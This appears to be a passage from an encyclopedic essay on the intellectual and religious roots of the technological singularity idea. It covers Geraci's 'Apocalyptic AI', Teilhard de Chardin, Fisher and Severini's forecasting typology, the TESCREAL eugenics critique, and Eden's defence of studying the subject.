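Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts and found that 30 per cent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, most often by Moravec or Kurzweil. He advertised the survey on robots.net and other websites, so it reached people who already followed the subject, and those who had read a book did not necessarily agree with it. The evidence from Second Life is more direct. According to an abstract on the Social Science Research Council's website, some of its residents had adopted Apocalyptic AI as a worldview that gave meaning to what they did there.

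Geraci also looked for influence on institutions. He pointed to a 2007 report by the Joint Economic Committee of the United States Congress, which cited Kurzweil and discussed the singularity, and to the more than 1,200 people who applied for the 40 places on Singularity University's first graduate programme. He also wrote that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. This is the weakest of his claims about influence, because the government's programme paid for a much wider range of research than the machines Kurzweil and Drexler described.

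The fieldwork shows that engineers knew the ideas and that some followers found them useful. It gives little support to the view that religious hopes drove robotics. Geraci agreed that Western robotics research does not depend on such hopes.

### Teilhard de Chardin

The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who studied at a Bible college before losing her faith, has suggested a more specific religious source. Fisher and Severini report that her 2021 book shows strong similarities, and "a possible direct historical link", between the singularity movement and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who died in 1955. Teilhard thought evolution was moving towards greater complexity and consciousness. He expected human minds to join in a single layer of thought around the Earth and finally to unite with God at what he called the Omega Point.

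Kurzweil's later work most closely resembles Teilhard's. In 2005 he traced his law of accelerating returns back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, and forward to a time when intelligence would saturate the universe. Like Teilhard, he saw the growth of order as the purpose of the process. Little of this resembles Moravec's early calculations or Vinge's arguments.

The most plausible historical link is the British biologist Julian Huxley. He was a friend of Teilhard, wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's main book, and popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. Huxley connects Teilhard with the transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology, but not with the singularity writers, who began publishing two decades later. Vinge and Kurzweil credited von Neumann and Good as their predecessors. The evidence that Teilhard directly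 influenced them is therefore weak, although their ideas do resemble his.

### Disagreements about how history works

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they hold different beliefs about technological change. Their explanation doesn't rely on religion. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and divide each camp by how certain its members claim to be. Their strong skeptics include the philosopher Margaret Boden, who objects to long-term forecasts, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years.

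| | Transformationalists | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) | Nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead (Boden, Acemoglu) |
| Weak | The transformation is likely but not certain (Bostrom) | Long forecasts are possible, but Kurzweil's model of growth is wrong (Modis) |

Fisher and Severini credit Vinge with the first published claim that the singularity was inevitable. In his 1983 article he wrote that nobody could yet predict the technical route to it, and that the route was not important. By 1993 he had three reasons to expect it: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion and competition. Fisher and Severini see Kurzweil's law as the most ambitious attempt to make the conclusion certain, because it treats the singularity as part of the history of the universe.

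Their label suits Kurzweil better than Vinge, who by 2005 considered the singularity likely but not certain, a view that fits their definition of weak transformationalism.

They identify three questions that everyone in the dispute has to answer. The first is whether a machine can be intelligent and whether people could recognise it if it were. The second is how far ahead anyone should try to forecast. The third is whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that slow them down. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, progresses steadily if the two grow together, and reaches a singularity if innovations grow faster.

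Fisher and Severini say that none of these questions can be answered with scientific proof, but they cite evidence that bears on the last one. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that research productivity in the United States was halving about every 13 years, so research effort would have to double in that time to keep progress constant. Fisher and Severini also note that Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent, but it has passed 90 per cent in the United States. Such evidence can count against a model of growth, even if it cannot establish the shape of history as a whole.

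They also make the transformationalists' task look harder than it is. They write that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must believe that technology will keep improving exponentially, but neither Drexler's leap to a plateau nor Good's intelligence explosion requires this.

Historians and critics argue that the idea spreads partly through competition. A company that believes human-level AI is inevitable has a reason to build it first, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. If enough of them join the race, their belief helps bring about what they predicted. This explains why the idea could matter to governments and investors who had no interest in living forever.

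### The claim of a link with eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, give a more hostile account of the idea's origins. In a 2024 paper they asked why so many AI researchers want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. They traced the goal to the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America, which tried to improve the population by influencing who had children. They believe that some of the eugenicists' attitudes have survived, including racism, ableism and sexism, according to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society.

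Gebru and Torres group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, which looks forward to minds spreading through the universe
- Rationalism, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking
- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future

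Part of Gebru and Torres's evidence is Huxley, president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. According to a text from the University of Fribourg, he told a symposium in 1962 that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that it was damaging human heredity. They also point to people and organisations that belong to several of the movements, and to beliefs that the movements share. *Whose Safety?* (2026) summarises two of these beliefs: a reliance on the eugenicists' ideas about IQ and an expectation of either utopia or apocalypse. It adds that the promised utopia, though described as a future for all humanity, leaves out Black people and other marginalised groups. Syed Mustafa Ali had earlier criticised Geraci's study of Apocalyptic AI on similar grounds, for ignoring race and colonialism.

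Huxley connects eugenics with transhumanism, but this does not show that the singularity argument came from either. Good and Moravec argued from what machines could do, not from human heredity. Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper, dates the transhumanist movement to the late 1980s, several years after Vinge's *Omni* article. The Extropians then adopted both transhumanism and the singularity, so Gebru and Torres explain the movement that grew up around the singularity better than they explain the original arguments.

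The shared interest in ranking intelligence is a closer link. Good and Moravec both placed animals, people and machines on a single scale, and eugenicists also ranked people by intelligence. But the eugenicists used their ranking to decide who should have children, which neither Good nor Moravec proposed.

Critics of the acronym TESCREAL doubt that it identifies a single ideology. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label conveys anything about the loosely connected beliefs it covers. Some people grouped under the label also want opposite things. *Whose Safety?* argues that fear of an apocalypse drives the group's members to build AGI first. That may be true of some companies, but Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop building it.

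Others see a break between Huxley and his successors. *Silicon Valley’s Bonfire of the Vainglorious*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, contrasts his hope of improving society as a whole with the Californian transhumanists' interest in perfecting themselves. Many transhumanists also say they want enhancement to be a free choice, whereas eugenicists used force, sterilising more than 20,000 people in California alone. But British and American eugenicists often relied on persuasion too, so voluntary enhancement could still continue part of their programme.

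*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes the charge as part of a dispute between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study the control of future systems. Some in the first group say these ideologies undermine the second group's moral and intellectual legitimacy. Even if these critics are right about the second group's history, the danger from future systems could still be real, because people with bad motives can notice a real problem.

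Gebru and Torres also give a reason not to build AGI that does not depend on whether eugenicists had anything to do with the idea. They say that engineers can test the safety of a system built for a specific purpose, but cannot properly test the safety of one as poorly defined as AGI.

### Whether the subject deserves academic study

Academics have also disagreed about whether to discuss the singularity at all. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that critics were trying to discredit the debate itself. He cited people who dismissed it as cultish, and an American think-tank that had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for warning about AI.

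Amnon Eden was defending his own work. He helped organise conference sessions on the singularity in Barcelona and Munich in 2009 and 2010, then co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a collection in which a short rebuttal follows each essay. He reported that nobody at the sessions argued for ignoring the risks of AI. This is poor evidence of agreement among experts, because people who thought the subject worthless had little reason to attend.

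Eden conceded a good deal to the critics. He found that accounts of the singularity disagreed about its causes, its timing and even whether it was an event or a period, which made him doubt that the idea was coherent. But he concluded that all the careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He also separated two forecasts that newspapers often confuse. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human survival, while in the other, people become superintelligent by merging with technology. He thought films had made the confusion worse by leading the public to expect malevolent robots, when most serious writers worried about machines that were indifferent to people.

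The critics in his collection show why the debate was worth having, since someone had to state the claim precisely before readers could weigh objections to it. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepted acceleration and superintelligence but rejected discontinuity, arguing that the step to superintelligence would be no more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier increases in complexity.

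Other institutions had begun to take the subject seriously by then. *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with a circulation of more than 385,000, published a special report on the singularity in June 2008, though most of its contributors thought the singularity was far off or impossible. Fisher and Severini partly blame universities for the poor quality of the debate, arguing that historians and social scientists dismissed questions about the very long term and left them to people in the technology industry.

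### What a resemblance to religion can show

Geraci did not assess whether the forecasts were accurate, but other writers have used the resemblance to religion as an objection. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", after the belief that Christ will carry the faithful to heaven. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) applies Geraci's comparison to the technology industry's current promises.

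A forecast can resemble a religious hope and still come true. The Book of Isaiah promises that the blind will see, and surgeons now restore sight to people with cataracts. But if people believe in the singularity because they are afraid to die, the number of believers is weak evidence that it will happen.

Fisher and Severini raise a similar problem about experts. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments for a date and relied instead on surveys of AI researchers, but Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those researchers had absorbed the same ideas. In one survey, only 31 per cent of the people invited replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. These problems are reasons to give the surveys less weight, but they do not show that the answers were wrong.

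The charge of faith is more serious when it means that believers lack evidence. Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors made this charge in Eden's collection, arguing that belief in the singularity is "fideistic", or based on faith instead of reason. An essay in *Popular Science* supported the charge with failed predictions. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1970 Minsky expected human-level AI in three to eight years. These errors are a good reason to distrust confident dates. The essay's other main argument, for which it quoted the writer Ramez Naam, was that AI was producing only better specialised systems. This was no longer true by 2026.

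Unlike the ancient apocalyptic writers, Moravec and Kurzweil gave figures that anyone can check, and some have proved right and others wrong. But these figures concern machines, and the two men offered no comparable test for the promises that most resemble religion, eternal life and the return of the dead. Even if a computer reaches the required speed on time, that would not show whether an uploaded person has survived.
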